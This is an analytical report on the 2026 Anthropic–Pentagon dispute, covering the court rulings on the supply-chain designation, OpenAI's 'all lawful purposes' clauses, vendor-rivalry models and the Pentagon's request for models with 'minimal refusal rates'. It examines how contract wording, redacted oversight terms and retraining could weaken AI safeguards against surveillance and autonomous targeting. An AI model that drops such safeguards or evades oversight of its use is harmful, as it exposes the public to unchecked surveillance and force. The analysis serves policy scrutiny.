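Anthropic defended its two limits on different grounds. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing statutes "w[ere] not written to address", so a promise to obey the law protects people less than it used to. For example, an agency might lawfully hold a million scattered records about a city's residents. When analysts had to read them one by one, the labour involved kept most residents' lives private. A model could assemble a profile of every resident in a weekend, without anyone breaking a rule. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

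Anthropic's objection on weapons was that Claude was too unreliable, given how grave a mistake would be. Amodei publicly stated that some uses were outside what "today's technology can safely and reliably do", but he did not rule out fully autonomous weapons for good. Anthropic could therefore drop its objection on weapons if models became reliable enough, and its objection on surveillance if a better statute were passed.

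Anthropic also denied that it was claiming a veto. It acknowledged that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the department to another vendor. A supplier does not control a customer that can leave at any time with the supplier's help. This argument is persuasive for a fixed limit that both sides know before they sign. It is weaker for an exception that the company grants or withholds during an operation, which is why Michael emphasized the phone call.

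Neither side's account fits easily with what Anthropic could do in practice. The company could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it, which undercuts the fear of a sudden shutdown. It also could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it could not have detected a breach of its limits and had to trust the department to keep its promise to observe them.

### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth based the designation on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts.

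| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
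| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |

#### Judge Lin's ruling

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, had already blocked the measures temporarily on 26 March. In August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She read Section 3252 as aimed at hidden acts, such as a hostile supplier putting malicious code into a military network, and found that arguing openly about a contract is not such an act. The government had first argued that Anthropic might have a back door into its models. It later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

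The law also requires the secretary to explain to Congress which less drastic measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth's six identical letters to congressional committees did not include this explanation. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could have removed Claude under its ordinary purchasing rules, with Anthropic's cooperation.

On free speech, Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. The two limits had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon raised no security objection to them and praised Claude's performance. Nobody in the department's records mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. Michael's memo justifying the designation listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among its reasons. Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance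 to reply before it acted.

The widest measure was Hegseth's ban on commercial activity, and the government conceded that no statute authorised it. Under Hegseth's post, a firm that sold boots to the army and used Claude to answer customers' emails would have had to drop Claude or risk its army contract, although the emails had nothing to do with military systems. Lin set aside the ban, the Section 3252 designation and the steps that other agencies had taken under Trump's order. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers. She did not require the Pentagon to buy anything, since both sides agreed that it may choose its own AI vendor.

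#### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation under the 2018 Act. They held that the Act does not require an enemy or a bad motive, writing that the question "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the judges read "manipulate" as skilfully arrange or control, and "deny" as decline to grant. A company can meet that definition openly and with good intentions by training its model to avoid some tasks and withholding permission for others.

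The majority accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude through training and said that this was enough, because the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version indefinitely. In the California case, Anthropic replied that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides whether to deploy it. Fortune (2026) reported that government lawyers had argued in that case that models are too large and opaque for the department to evaluate. If that is right, the concern applies to every vendor's model, and Anthropic differs only in its refusal.

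On free speech, the majority disagreed with Lin about why the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic. It held that the reason was Anthropic's refusal of a contract term the department thought essential, not its views on AI regulation. It also excused the lack of advance notice, reasoning that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference. Anthropic had received the department's reasons on 19 March and answered them, and Hegseth had refused to reconsider on 3 June.

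Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the Act lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", she read it as covering only deliberate subversion by deceptive means, not an "honest and upfront" restriction in a contract. She added that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

#### Where the rulings conflict

Both courts can be right about the statutes, since the D.C. Circuit said that it had no quarrel with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But they disagree about why the Pentagon acted, and the record has evidence for each answer. Hegseth's ultimatum tied the threat to the contract terms, which supports the majority. In support of Lin's view, Trump and Hegseth filled their announcements with complaints about "woke" politics and "virtue-signaling", and Michael kept negotiating after his own memo had called Anthropic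 an unacceptable threat.

The courts' disagreement matters to other vendors. If Lin is right that the punishment was for speaking out, a vendor that refuses quietly might lose only the contract. But if the majority is right, any refusal of an essential term can lead to a designation.

Critics of the D.C. Circuit have focused on its method. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the panel relied on a dictionary to define key words when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The objection is strong for a statute on supply-chain security, though courts often start with ordinary meaning. Oddly, the majority's reading would also mean that a vendor "manipulates" its product by enforcing a licence that restricts what customers may do, as many software licences do.

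Neither case is over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its claim that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. In California, the government appealed against Lin's temporary order of March. The Ninth Circuit put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and it was still open in October.

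### When the Pentagon stopped using Claude

The removal order of 5 March set a deadline at the start of September, but the Pentagon may have stopped using Claude before or after that date. Hegseth required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months so that the Pentagon could change vendors smoothly. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which covers the Washington case, reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems.

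Lin's order of 26 March blocked the Section 3252 designation and Trump's ban. In April, the National Review opinion article *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* said the administration was reportedly letting government employees and contractors keep using Claude. But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act, so the Pentagon could continue removing Claude. The court gave more weight to the department's control over AI supplies during an active war than to what it called a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company.

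Lin cited news reports indicating that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy Anthropic's new Mythos model at about the same time. Senior White House officials were discussing Mythos with Amodei that month. The government was therefore removing one Anthropic model from military systems while seeking access to another, so any single date for the end of the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's models would be misleading.

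### Eight agreements and a civilian clause

In May 2026, with the designation in force and the appeal pending, the Pentagon reached agreements with eight other companies for "lawful operational use" of their models. The phrase has the same effect as "any lawful use", although some vendors say such agreements include their own limits, as OpenAI did in February. Anthropic's refusal had not left the Pentagon short of suppliers, and each of the eight negotiated knowing what the Pentagon had done to Anthropic for refusing.

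The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the civilian government, moved in the same direction. It had made Claude available to all three branches of government in August 2025, but suspended Anthropic's models on the day of Trump's order. In March 2026 it proposed a contract clause that would give the government the right to use a vendor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose", and it softened the text in June after receiving comments. The two drafts show what GSA wanted and how much it was willing to compromise, but the clause binds vendors only once it is in their contracts.

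Unlike the Pentagon's clause, the civilian clause would apply to civilian offices, including those that pay benefits, inspect workplaces and process visas. These offices have the kind of power over residents that Anthropic's surveillance limit was about. A vendor can refuse the Pentagon's terms and still sell to civilian agencies, as long as nobody punishes it for the refusal. If both buyers insist on the same term, a vendor that refuses it loses the whole federal market.

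The June revision is a small sign that pressure can also change a buyer's terms. GSA published its text, asked for comments and then changed it. The Pentagon, by contrast, wrote its rule in an internal strategy memo and enforced it in private negotiations, where vendors could object only by refusing.

### What a penalty does to the four vendors

The four-vendor example, where the contract is worth 200 and dropping the limit costs 80, shows what a penalty adds to an ordinary loss of business. Without a penalty, two vendors drop the limit, and a third would lose 13.3 by doing the same.

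If the buyer imposes a penalty *P* on any vendor that keeps its limit, such a vendor gets −*P* once another has taken the contract. The third vendor would get −13.3 by dropping its limit, so it drops the limit once *P* exceeds 13.3. The fourth would get 50 − 80 = −30 by doing the same, so it drops its limit once *P* exceeds 30. Above 30, each vendor does better by dropping its limit, whatever the others do.

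Whether this is still a race to the bottom depends on what the vendors would choose together. Suppose that if all four kept the limit, the buyer would buy from them anyway but still impose the penalty. Each vendor would then get 50 − *P*, compared with −30 if all four dropped the limit, so keeping it together is better as long as *P* is below 80.

| Penalty *P* | Vendors that drop the limit | Would all four gain from an agreement to keep it? |
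|---|---|---|
| Below 13.3 | Two | Yes |
| 13.3 to 30 | Three | Yes |
| 30 to 80 | Four | Yes |
| Above 80 | Four | No |

With a penalty of 50, for example, the vendors all drop the limit and get −30 each, though they would have broken even if they had all kept it. Rivalry and the buyer's power both contribute to this result. With a penalty of 100, they would drop the limit even if they could act as one company, so rivalry no longer explains the outcome. A single vendor with no rivals would also drop the limit once *P* passes 80, because it gets 200 − *P* by keeping it and 120 by dropping it.

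#### What a refusal reveals

In reality, vendors would lose different amounts by dropping the limit, and a refusal gives some indication of how much. Let *c* be one vendor's loss. If the other three have dropped the limit, this vendor gets 50 − *c* by following them and −*P* by holding out, so it holds out only if *c* is greater than 50 + *P*. When the penalty is 100, a vendor that still refuses must expect to lose more than 150 by dropping the limit, or three times its share of the contract.

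Acceptance reveals much less. A vendor with a *c* of 10 would have dropped the limit without a penalty, and a vendor with a *c* of 140 drops it only because of the penalty of 100, but both sign the same contract. The eight agreements of May 2026 therefore cannot show how many of the companies gave up something they valued. Hegseth's remark that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns suggests that some had little to give up, but he had a reason to exaggerate.

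Anthropic's refusal fits the formula, but a high *c* doesn't prove that the company acted on conscience alone. The *c* term covers everything Anthropic would lose by giving way, including customers and staff who might leave because they chose the company for its caution. Anthropic told the Pentagon that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had started the company, which is both a moral claim and a commercial one.

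The second caution is that on 26 February Anthropic faced only the threat of a designation. If a vendor thinks there is only a 40% chance that a penalty of 100 will be imposed and survive in court, it counts the penalty as 40, and its refusal shows only that *c* is above 90. Anthropic may well have thought the odds were low, because no American company had received the label before and it had grounds to sue.

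### A buyer's penalty and a rival's offer

A vendor that loses a contract to a rival loses one sale, but the Pentagon also tried to take away Anthropic's sales to third parties. Those sales made up most of the threatened loss. The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, while Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic had reason to estimate high because it was suing over the losses, but even a tenth of its estimate would be at least about the size of the contract. More than a hundred business customers had also asked the company what the measures meant for them.

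No judge has suggested that the Pentagon must buy a model with limits it dislikes, so the ordinary pressure of lost business remains whatever happens on appeal. Lin's ruling removed the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic and the ban across civilian agencies, but the D.C. Circuit left the Pentagon's own exclusion in place. The courts have so far reduced *P* in the example, but not to zero.

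A dominant buyer doesn't need vendors to know each other's contract terms, either. Secret contracts hide those terms from rivals, but the Pentagon sees all its own contracts and can propose the same wording to every vendor. It also needs to punish only once, as long as the other vendors notice.

This kind of pressure can also have no visible effect on the published rules. The Pentagon needed only a change to its own terms, and Anthropic agreed to most of what it asked for while making its public rules on weapons and tracking stricter.

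A single buyer's demands can also have reasons unrelated to the limits. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei told staff that the administration disliked Anthropic for not supporting Trump and for backing AI regulation. If he was right, the penalty was partly political, and a vendor on better terms with the administration might have kept the same two limits with a lighter penalty. This is hard to test because no other vendor is known to have refused the same demand in the same way.

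But the Pentagon's power depended partly on competition among vendors. Hegseth's threat to do without Claude would have been much less convincing in 2025, when agencies had fewer substitutes for it in top secret work. A buyer that punishes a vendor also loses the use of its model. The government's interest in Mythos, weeks after it had called Anthropic a danger to national security, shows how quickly that loss can become more serious when a vendor has something its rivals lack.

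The most important question is therefore what the Pentagon would have done if every vendor had refused, and the evidence is mixed. It had bought Claude with both limits in force for about two years, and Michael thought a deal was close even after the designation. That suggests it might have accepted the limits, in which case the vendors lost something by not refusing together. But Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to take Claude without the limits, and an agreement among vendors would not have protected them from being legally compelled.

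## What "any lawful use" and negotiated limits permit in practice

A contract can limit a government customer in two ways. It can prohibit a use outright, even where the law allows it, as Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans did. Or it can permit every lawful use and have the customer promise to follow particular laws and policies. If the Pentagon relaxes one of its policies, that promise may weaken without any change to the contract, but an outright prohibition would not. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, reached hours after the break with Anthropic, mostly takes the second approach.

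### OpenAI's clauses and the March amendment

OpenAI announced its three limits on 28 February 2026, the day after it signed, and published part of the contract below them. The limits in the published clauses are narrower than the announced ones. The clauses let the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes" and bar it from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". On surveillance, the Pentagon promised to obey a list of existing rules, including the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), and to avoid "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities".

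Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped Claude reach the top of the App Store, according to Tillipman's *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then approached Emil Michael at the Pentagon. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by 3 March the two sides had agreed on stricter surveillance terms but had not formally signed them.

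| Subject | Limit that OpenAI announced | Clause of 27 February | Amendment published on 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring", as defined by existing law | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with bought data |
| Weapons | No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent direction where a rule requires human control | No change |
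| Other decisions | No high-stakes automated decisions | None that existing rules reserve for a person | No change |

Under the amendment, the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law, sees two weaknesses in the new text. The first is the opening phrase, "Consistent with applicable laws", which could either reinforce the prohibition or reduce it to what the law already forbids. Tillipman thinks the second reading fits the rest of the agreement better, because the Pentagon is the first, and often the only, interpreter of those laws. The second is the word "intentionally", which could exempt information about Americans that turns up during some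 other task.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI relies on more than the wording. It runs the models on cloud servers instead of giving the Pentagon copies, and it controls what it calls its safety stack, the filters and other safeguards around the model. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI argues that these arrangements make its limits easier to enforce than Anthropic's, and that other laboratories had weakened their technical safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. The comparison has some merit, since Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts.

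OpenAI has responded to the worry that the Pentagon could rewrite its own policies by saying that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". The published text only partly supports this. It gives a date for DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, but only in a sentence about testing. The phrases "all lawful purposes" and "Department policy" have no date. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous writers who consulted an expert in national security law, calls OpenAI's reading highly unusual for a contract. The unpublished parts of the contract might settle whether that reading is correct.

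### Location and browsing data bought from brokers

Data brokers sell records of where phones have been and which websites people have visited. Suppose a Pentagon office buys a year of these records for 20 million phones in the United States and asks a model to combine them and describe each owner's habits, friends and political views.

Existing law leaves much of this open. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for long-term location records from a phone company. But investigators there had obtained the records through a court order, so an agency can argue that data on open sale is different. FISA deals mainly with interception and other compelled collection, and a purchase involves neither. Executive Order 12333, which the contract also lists, restricts what intelligence agencies may collect about Americans, but a president can change it. Astral Codex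 Ten concludes that the government may analyse bought data in bulk, with some phone location data as the main exception.

The example is plausible. US Senator Warren (2026) wrote in a July 2026 letter to Hegseth that the Pentagon regularly acquires vast commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data. The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does "all lawful use" of AI mean?* (2026) warns, as Anthropic did, that AI could change the practical limits of surveillance even if an agency obtained every dataset legally.

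The February clauses would do little to stop the project, because they refer back to the same laws. The March amendment is much better because it forbids "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans and mentions "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Deliberately profiling 20 million phone owners breaks that rule on any ordinary reading. The Pentagon's best defence would be to argue that the opening words limit the ban to illegal surveillance, which is the first weakness Tillipman identifies.

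Now suppose the office is looking for foreign spies and asks which phones have visited both a certain naval base and a certain embassy. The model searches all 20 million records and returns 60 phones, 45 of which belong to Americans. The office can say that it did not intend to monitor Americans and that their names were a by-product.

A flat ban on *mass* domestic surveillance would not clearly settle this case either, since the search covers millions of people but singles out only 60. But a vendor could use a log of whose records the model processed to argue that a search was "mass". Proving that it was "intentional" would be much harder, because that depends on what officials had in mind.

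Even a perfect clause would bind only OpenAI and the Pentagon. An office that OpenAI turned away could use another vendor's model on the same records, unless that vendor had a similar limit.

### A spoken order to a drone swarm

The drone swarm trial that Shoker wrote about is a $100 million Pentagon contest, launched in January 2026, for software that lets a commander control a swarm by voice. The Decoder describes five phases, ending in real-world tests. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that two of the competing companies had partnered with OpenAI. According to Bloomberg's anonymous sources, OpenAI's technology would only translate the orders and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets.

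The current version of DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), covers whole weapon systems, so the rules for a speech model used with drones can depend on what the drones do. According to the definitions in DefenseScoop (2023), a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, while an autonomous one can select and engage targets without further operator input after activation. The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles.

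| Spoken order | Who picks the target | Directive 3000.09 | OpenAI's published clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph the bridge (unarmed drones) | Nobody | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Hit the two trucks beside the bridge | The commander | Semi-autonomous: design and testing rules | Probably allows it, since the model passes on a person's choice |
| Destroy any armoured vehicle in the valley | The drones' own software | Autonomous: usually senior review as well | Probably allows it, since the model only relays the order |
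| The same order, with the model assigning vehicles to drones | The model | Autonomous: usually senior review as well | Forbids it only if a rule requires human control |

Senior review requires three top officials to approve a weapon before formal development and three to approve it again before the forces use it. Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the first three. A swarm that can carry out the valley order needs the review even if commanders mostly choose the targets themselves. The main exemptions are for weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles.

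The directive also covers the speech model's mistakes if the model is part of an armed system. For example, the drones may attack the wrong place if the model mishears "the second truck" as "the second track". The directive requires realistic testing and an interface that clearly shows operators which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. It sets out a procedure for building and approving such weapons and does not ban them.

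OpenAI's clause depends on a rule that requires human *control*, but the directive's central requirement is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for not clarifying ambiguities when it revised the directive that year. According to Astral Codex Ten, the US government has called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon and the situation. A Pentagon lawyer could therefore argue that a commander exercises enough judgment by launching the swarm, and that no policy requires control over each attack. On that reading, OpenAI's clause would not stop the model from assigning targets in the valley.

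OpenAI's announced flat ban on directing autonomous weapons would forbid that last case whatever the directive requires. It might still allow the model to relay the valley order to drones that choose their own targets, the gap Shoker pointed out. Anthropic's ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" is broader because it covers the activity itself, not just the model's part in it.

OpenAI adds that its cloud models cannot power such weapons, which would need a model on the drone itself. Astral Codex Ten objects that a cloud model could steer a drone remotely, as a human pilot does. Both have a point. DroneDJ (2026) notes that interference and limited bandwidth on battlefields force each drone to carry its own processing power, so a cloud model would often lose contact at the moment of attack. But a commander is more likely to have a connection, and could use a cloud model to interpret speech.

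The cloud argument fails completely for the open-weight models that contestants reportedly used in the trial, because these run without OpenAI's filters or staff.

### What the contract papers show about oversight

More than 400 pages of contract documents became public in September 2026, after The Intercept sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and later amendments. The government heavily redacted many of the pages.

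All four vendors agreed to exchange information with the Pentagon, brief it on future AI and take part in simulated scenarios. All four contracts also mention refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that such close cooperation casts doubt on the limits the companies say they have placed on the Pentagon. The phrase "autonomous systems" is weak evidence for that doubt, since it could refer to a supply truck rather than a weapon. But Anthropic, which later refused to allow autonomous weapons, had signed the same general wording as its rivals.

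OpenAI's amendment of 27 February lets the company place engineers in "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run military operations. It also has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted entirely. The released Google and xAI documents have no such section. However, The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' agreements on classified networks, so the comparison does not show that Google and xAI accepted less oversight.

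On-site engineers can see more than a distant vendor, but their job is to help the military use the system. Tillipman reports that Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." An engineer with security clearance who noticed a breach could not simply tell the public. The expert whom Astral Codex Ten consulted doubted that the Pentagon would give OpenAI's staff a meaningful role in sensitive operations.

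Vendors see still less when another company's product contains their model. Claude reached classified networks through Palantir's Maven Smart System, and it reportedly proposed targets there in the Iran war. On the first day of that war, an American airstrike killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. According to The Intercept, when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike, he said he did not know.

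### "Minimal refusal rates"

A vendor that controls a model's refusals can enforce a limit without waiting for anyone to report a breach. The Pentagon asked OpenAI to reduce its models' refusals. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes contract version P00003, under which OpenAI would deliver "Mission Models" for national security with "minimal refusal rates".

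OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that this was ever in the final contract. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the Pentagon had proposed the language in a draft, OpenAI had rejected it and the Pentagon had removed it. The evidence is confusing:

- The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received carries a draft mark.
- Both sides signed a separate document on 6 February, which indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of a version with the same number.
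- A government lawyer confirmed that the disputed document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and days later said it was not the final version.
- The 27 February contract has a section with the same heading about Mission Models, but the government redacted all its text.

OpenAI's denial is specific, and releasing the correct document could disprove it, so the company would be taking a large risk if the denial were false. The Pentagon's spokesman said only that the phrase does not appear "in any active" contract, so earlier versions may have included it. The Intercept has an interest of its own because it is suing OpenAI over copyright. The papers establish that the Pentagon sought the clause, but nobody has produced the document that would show what replaced it.

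The phrase is also ambiguous. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, takes it to mean few or no safeguards, but it could mean something milder. Suppose military staff send a model 1,000 prompts, of which 900 are routine, 90 look alarming but are permitted (such as a request to summarise a captured manual on nerve gas), and 10 would break one of OpenAI's limits. A model that refuses the last two groups refuses 10% of the prompts. Training it to accept the 90 permitted prompts would lower the rate to 1% and leave every limit in place. "Minimal" could mean that 1%, or it could mean 0%, which would remove the limits.

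OpenAI says it keeps control of its safeguards and would not remove important ones to improve performance. Yet Tillipman reads Hegseth's January demand for models without usage constraints as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms. If OpenAI's filter blocks a lawful request, the published clauses do not settle whether the filter or "all lawful purposes" prevails, though the redacted oversight section may. Altman told staff he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to tolerate a safety stack that "annoys them", and predicted that a rival, probably xAI, would offer to do whatever the government wanted.

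### What a breach costs

OpenAI says its remedy for a breach is to terminate the contract. The ordinary federal purchasing rules, which usually require a supplier in a dispute to keep working and claim money later, probably do not apply here. HigherGov, a contracts database, lists OpenAI's 2025 award as an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible type that the Pentagon uses for prototypes, and the February 2026 contract amends that award. Tillipman explains that a supplier under such an agreement has only the rights it negotiated. Most of the rights OpenAI negotiated are unpublished.

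Termination is a poor way to stop a single misuse because it comes after the event and withdraws the model from every user, including staff who use it to plan fuel deliveries. A vendor would hesitate to terminate over one doubtful search of purchased data, especially after Anthropic's designation. The government might also not let the vendor leave. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that, if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep the model until it had a replacement. The people whose information is in the purchased data would normally have no claim under the contract, because they are not parties to it.

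A filter that blocks a prompt avoids these problems, so OpenAI's control over its safeguards is more useful than its right to terminate. That control is also the part of the agreement outsiders know least about.

### Why similar wording can hide different practice

Comparing the two companies' defence terms on paper gives a misleading picture of which was stricter.

| | Anthropic, before the break | OpenAI, as amended in March 2026 |
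|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Flat ban on mass surveillance of Americans | Ban on intentional domestic surveillance, tied to existing law |
| Autonomous weapons | Flat ban | Ban only where a rule requires human control |
| Sight of use | Could not see prompts | Says it can verify use itself; oversight terms redacted |
| Changes to the deployed model | Could not alter it | Can update its filters |

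Anthropic's contract wording was stricter, but OpenAI reports stronger means of checking compliance. If OpenAI's filters work as it describes, the Pentagon's change of vendor may have loosened the contract text while making some forbidden uses harder. But if the Pentagon can insist on fewer refusals, the change loosened both the contract text and the limits in practice.

The eight agreements of May 2026 are even harder to compare because the companies sell different things. The companies are SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Oracle and Amazon Web Services sell computing power that runs other companies' models, and Reflection had not publicly released a model when Warren wrote in July. A company whose own models have no refusals to remove gives up little by accepting "lawful operational use". Warren asked Hegseth to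 provide the full terms and say whether they were identical for all eight companies, and complained that the Pentagon had refused earlier requests from Congress.

Counting the vendors that have accepted an any-lawful-use clause can overstate a race to the bottom, because some kept technical limits or had no limits to drop. The count can also understate one, because a vendor can keep a strict clause and quietly retrain its model to refuse less. The most direct test would be to give a vendor's public and military models the same prompts every few months and compare the refusals, but outsiders cannot access the military models.

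## Why companies loosened their rules or kept them

A company may loosen a rule because a rival has, a customer insists, its leaders have changed their minds about military work, or the old rule was badly written. Each of these reasons would produce a different pattern of policy changes.

- **Vendor rivalry:** a change follows a rival's change, or a sale lost to a rival with looser terms.
- **Buyer demand:** a change follows a contract, a negotiation or an ultimatum, and goes about as far as the buyer asked.
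- **Changed views about national security and China:** a change follows a political or military event, and happens even when no contract is in play.
- **Clearer product rules:** a change narrows a ban without ending it, and the same revision tidies up rules on unrelated subjects.

### The dated changes

| Change | What came before it | Explanations that fit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deletes "military and warfare", January 2024 | Growing Pentagon interest; possible work with DARPA | Buyer demand, clearer rules |
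| Anthropic allows selected agencies to do foreign intelligence analysis, June 2024 | OpenAI's change, five months earlier | Buyer demand, rivalry |
| Meta exempts US agencies and contractors, November 2024 | A report that Chinese military researchers had used Llama | National security, rivalry |
| Google drops its weapons and surveillance pledges, February 2025 | Meta's change; Trump's inauguration | National security, rivalry, expected demand |
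| Anthropic rewrites its rules on police use, September 2025 | Exceptions that had made the old text hard to follow | Clearer rules |
| Anthropic gives up most limits in its defence terms, autumn 2025 | The Pentagon's demand that it remove them all | Buyer demand |
| OpenAI accepts "all lawful purposes" for classified work, February 2026 | Hegseth's January memo; Anthropic's exclusion hours earlier | Buyer demand, rivalry |
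| Eight companies accept "lawful operational use", May 2026 | Anthropic's designation | Buyer demand, rivalry |

The first four changes took place within 13 months, which is consistent with rivalry. But the companies may instead have been responding to the same events, since in 2024 every vendor could see the Pentagon's growing interest in AI and the worsening relations between the United States and China. None of the four publicly cited a rival vendor's policy as its reason, but this is weak evidence against rivalry because few companies would admit to lowering a standard because a competitor had.

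The Pentagon awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, five months after the last of the four changes, so the vendors did not loosen their public rules to comply with those contracts. They may have done so to qualify for future contracts. OpenAI's spokesperson came close to admitting this in 2024 when he said the company wanted to be able to discuss national security work. Rivalry and buyer demand are hard to separate, because a vendor that expects a large customer also expects to compete for it.

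Changed views about national security explain Meta's exception best. Clegg announced the exception days after the report about Chinese researchers, and it depends on which country the user serves, as a policy based on alliances would. Llama was free to download, so Meta had less to gain from any one defence contract than a company that charges for each use. But Clegg also wanted American open models to become the world standard, which would help Meta against Chinese developers. A wish to beat foreign competitors could therefore have led to the same announcement.

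Google cited global competition for AI leadership when it dropped its promises not to build weapons and to avoid surveillance that violates international norms. That competition is a reason to build weapons for democracies, but it doesn't explain why Google dropped the surveillance promise. Expected demand from government customers would explain both changes.

Anthropic rewrote its police rules in 2025 to make them clearer, and Google may have changed its rules on automated decisions in December 2024 for the same reason. That reason explains less of OpenAI's January 2024 change, which reorganised the whole policy but replaced one of its plainest phrases with a vaguer one.

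### How the Pentagon used its vendors' rivalry

More is known about the negotiations of February 2026 than about the earlier changes. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reported that the Pentagon was negotiating with Google, OpenAI and xAI while it threatened Anthropic. One person involved conceded that the dispute also helped the Pentagon by showing the other three what to expect in their own talks. A senior official told Axios that one of the three had already accepted "all lawful use" at any level of classification, and another source said it was xAI. xAI had little to lose by accepting, since its public terms had no weapons ban.

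The Pentagon made its threat before it had a substitute for Claude, which was still the only model on its classified systems. An official conceded that replacing it would be massively disruptive. If the Pentagon had simply been choosing the vendor with the best terms, it would have had reason to keep Claude until another model was ready. Its readiness to accept the disruption suggests that it wanted to settle the principle, which supports the buyer-demand explanation. But xAI's acceptance, and the official's confidence that Google and OpenAI would follow, made the threat easier to carry out.

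According to the same report, some companies had already loosened their rules out of public view. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were available on the Pentagon's unclassified systems under agreements in which the three companies lifted their ordinary safeguards. One source thought that "all lawful use" hardly mattered there, since staff would mostly be making slides. Buyer demand would lead all three to make the same concession to the same customer, whatever they thought of each other's policies.

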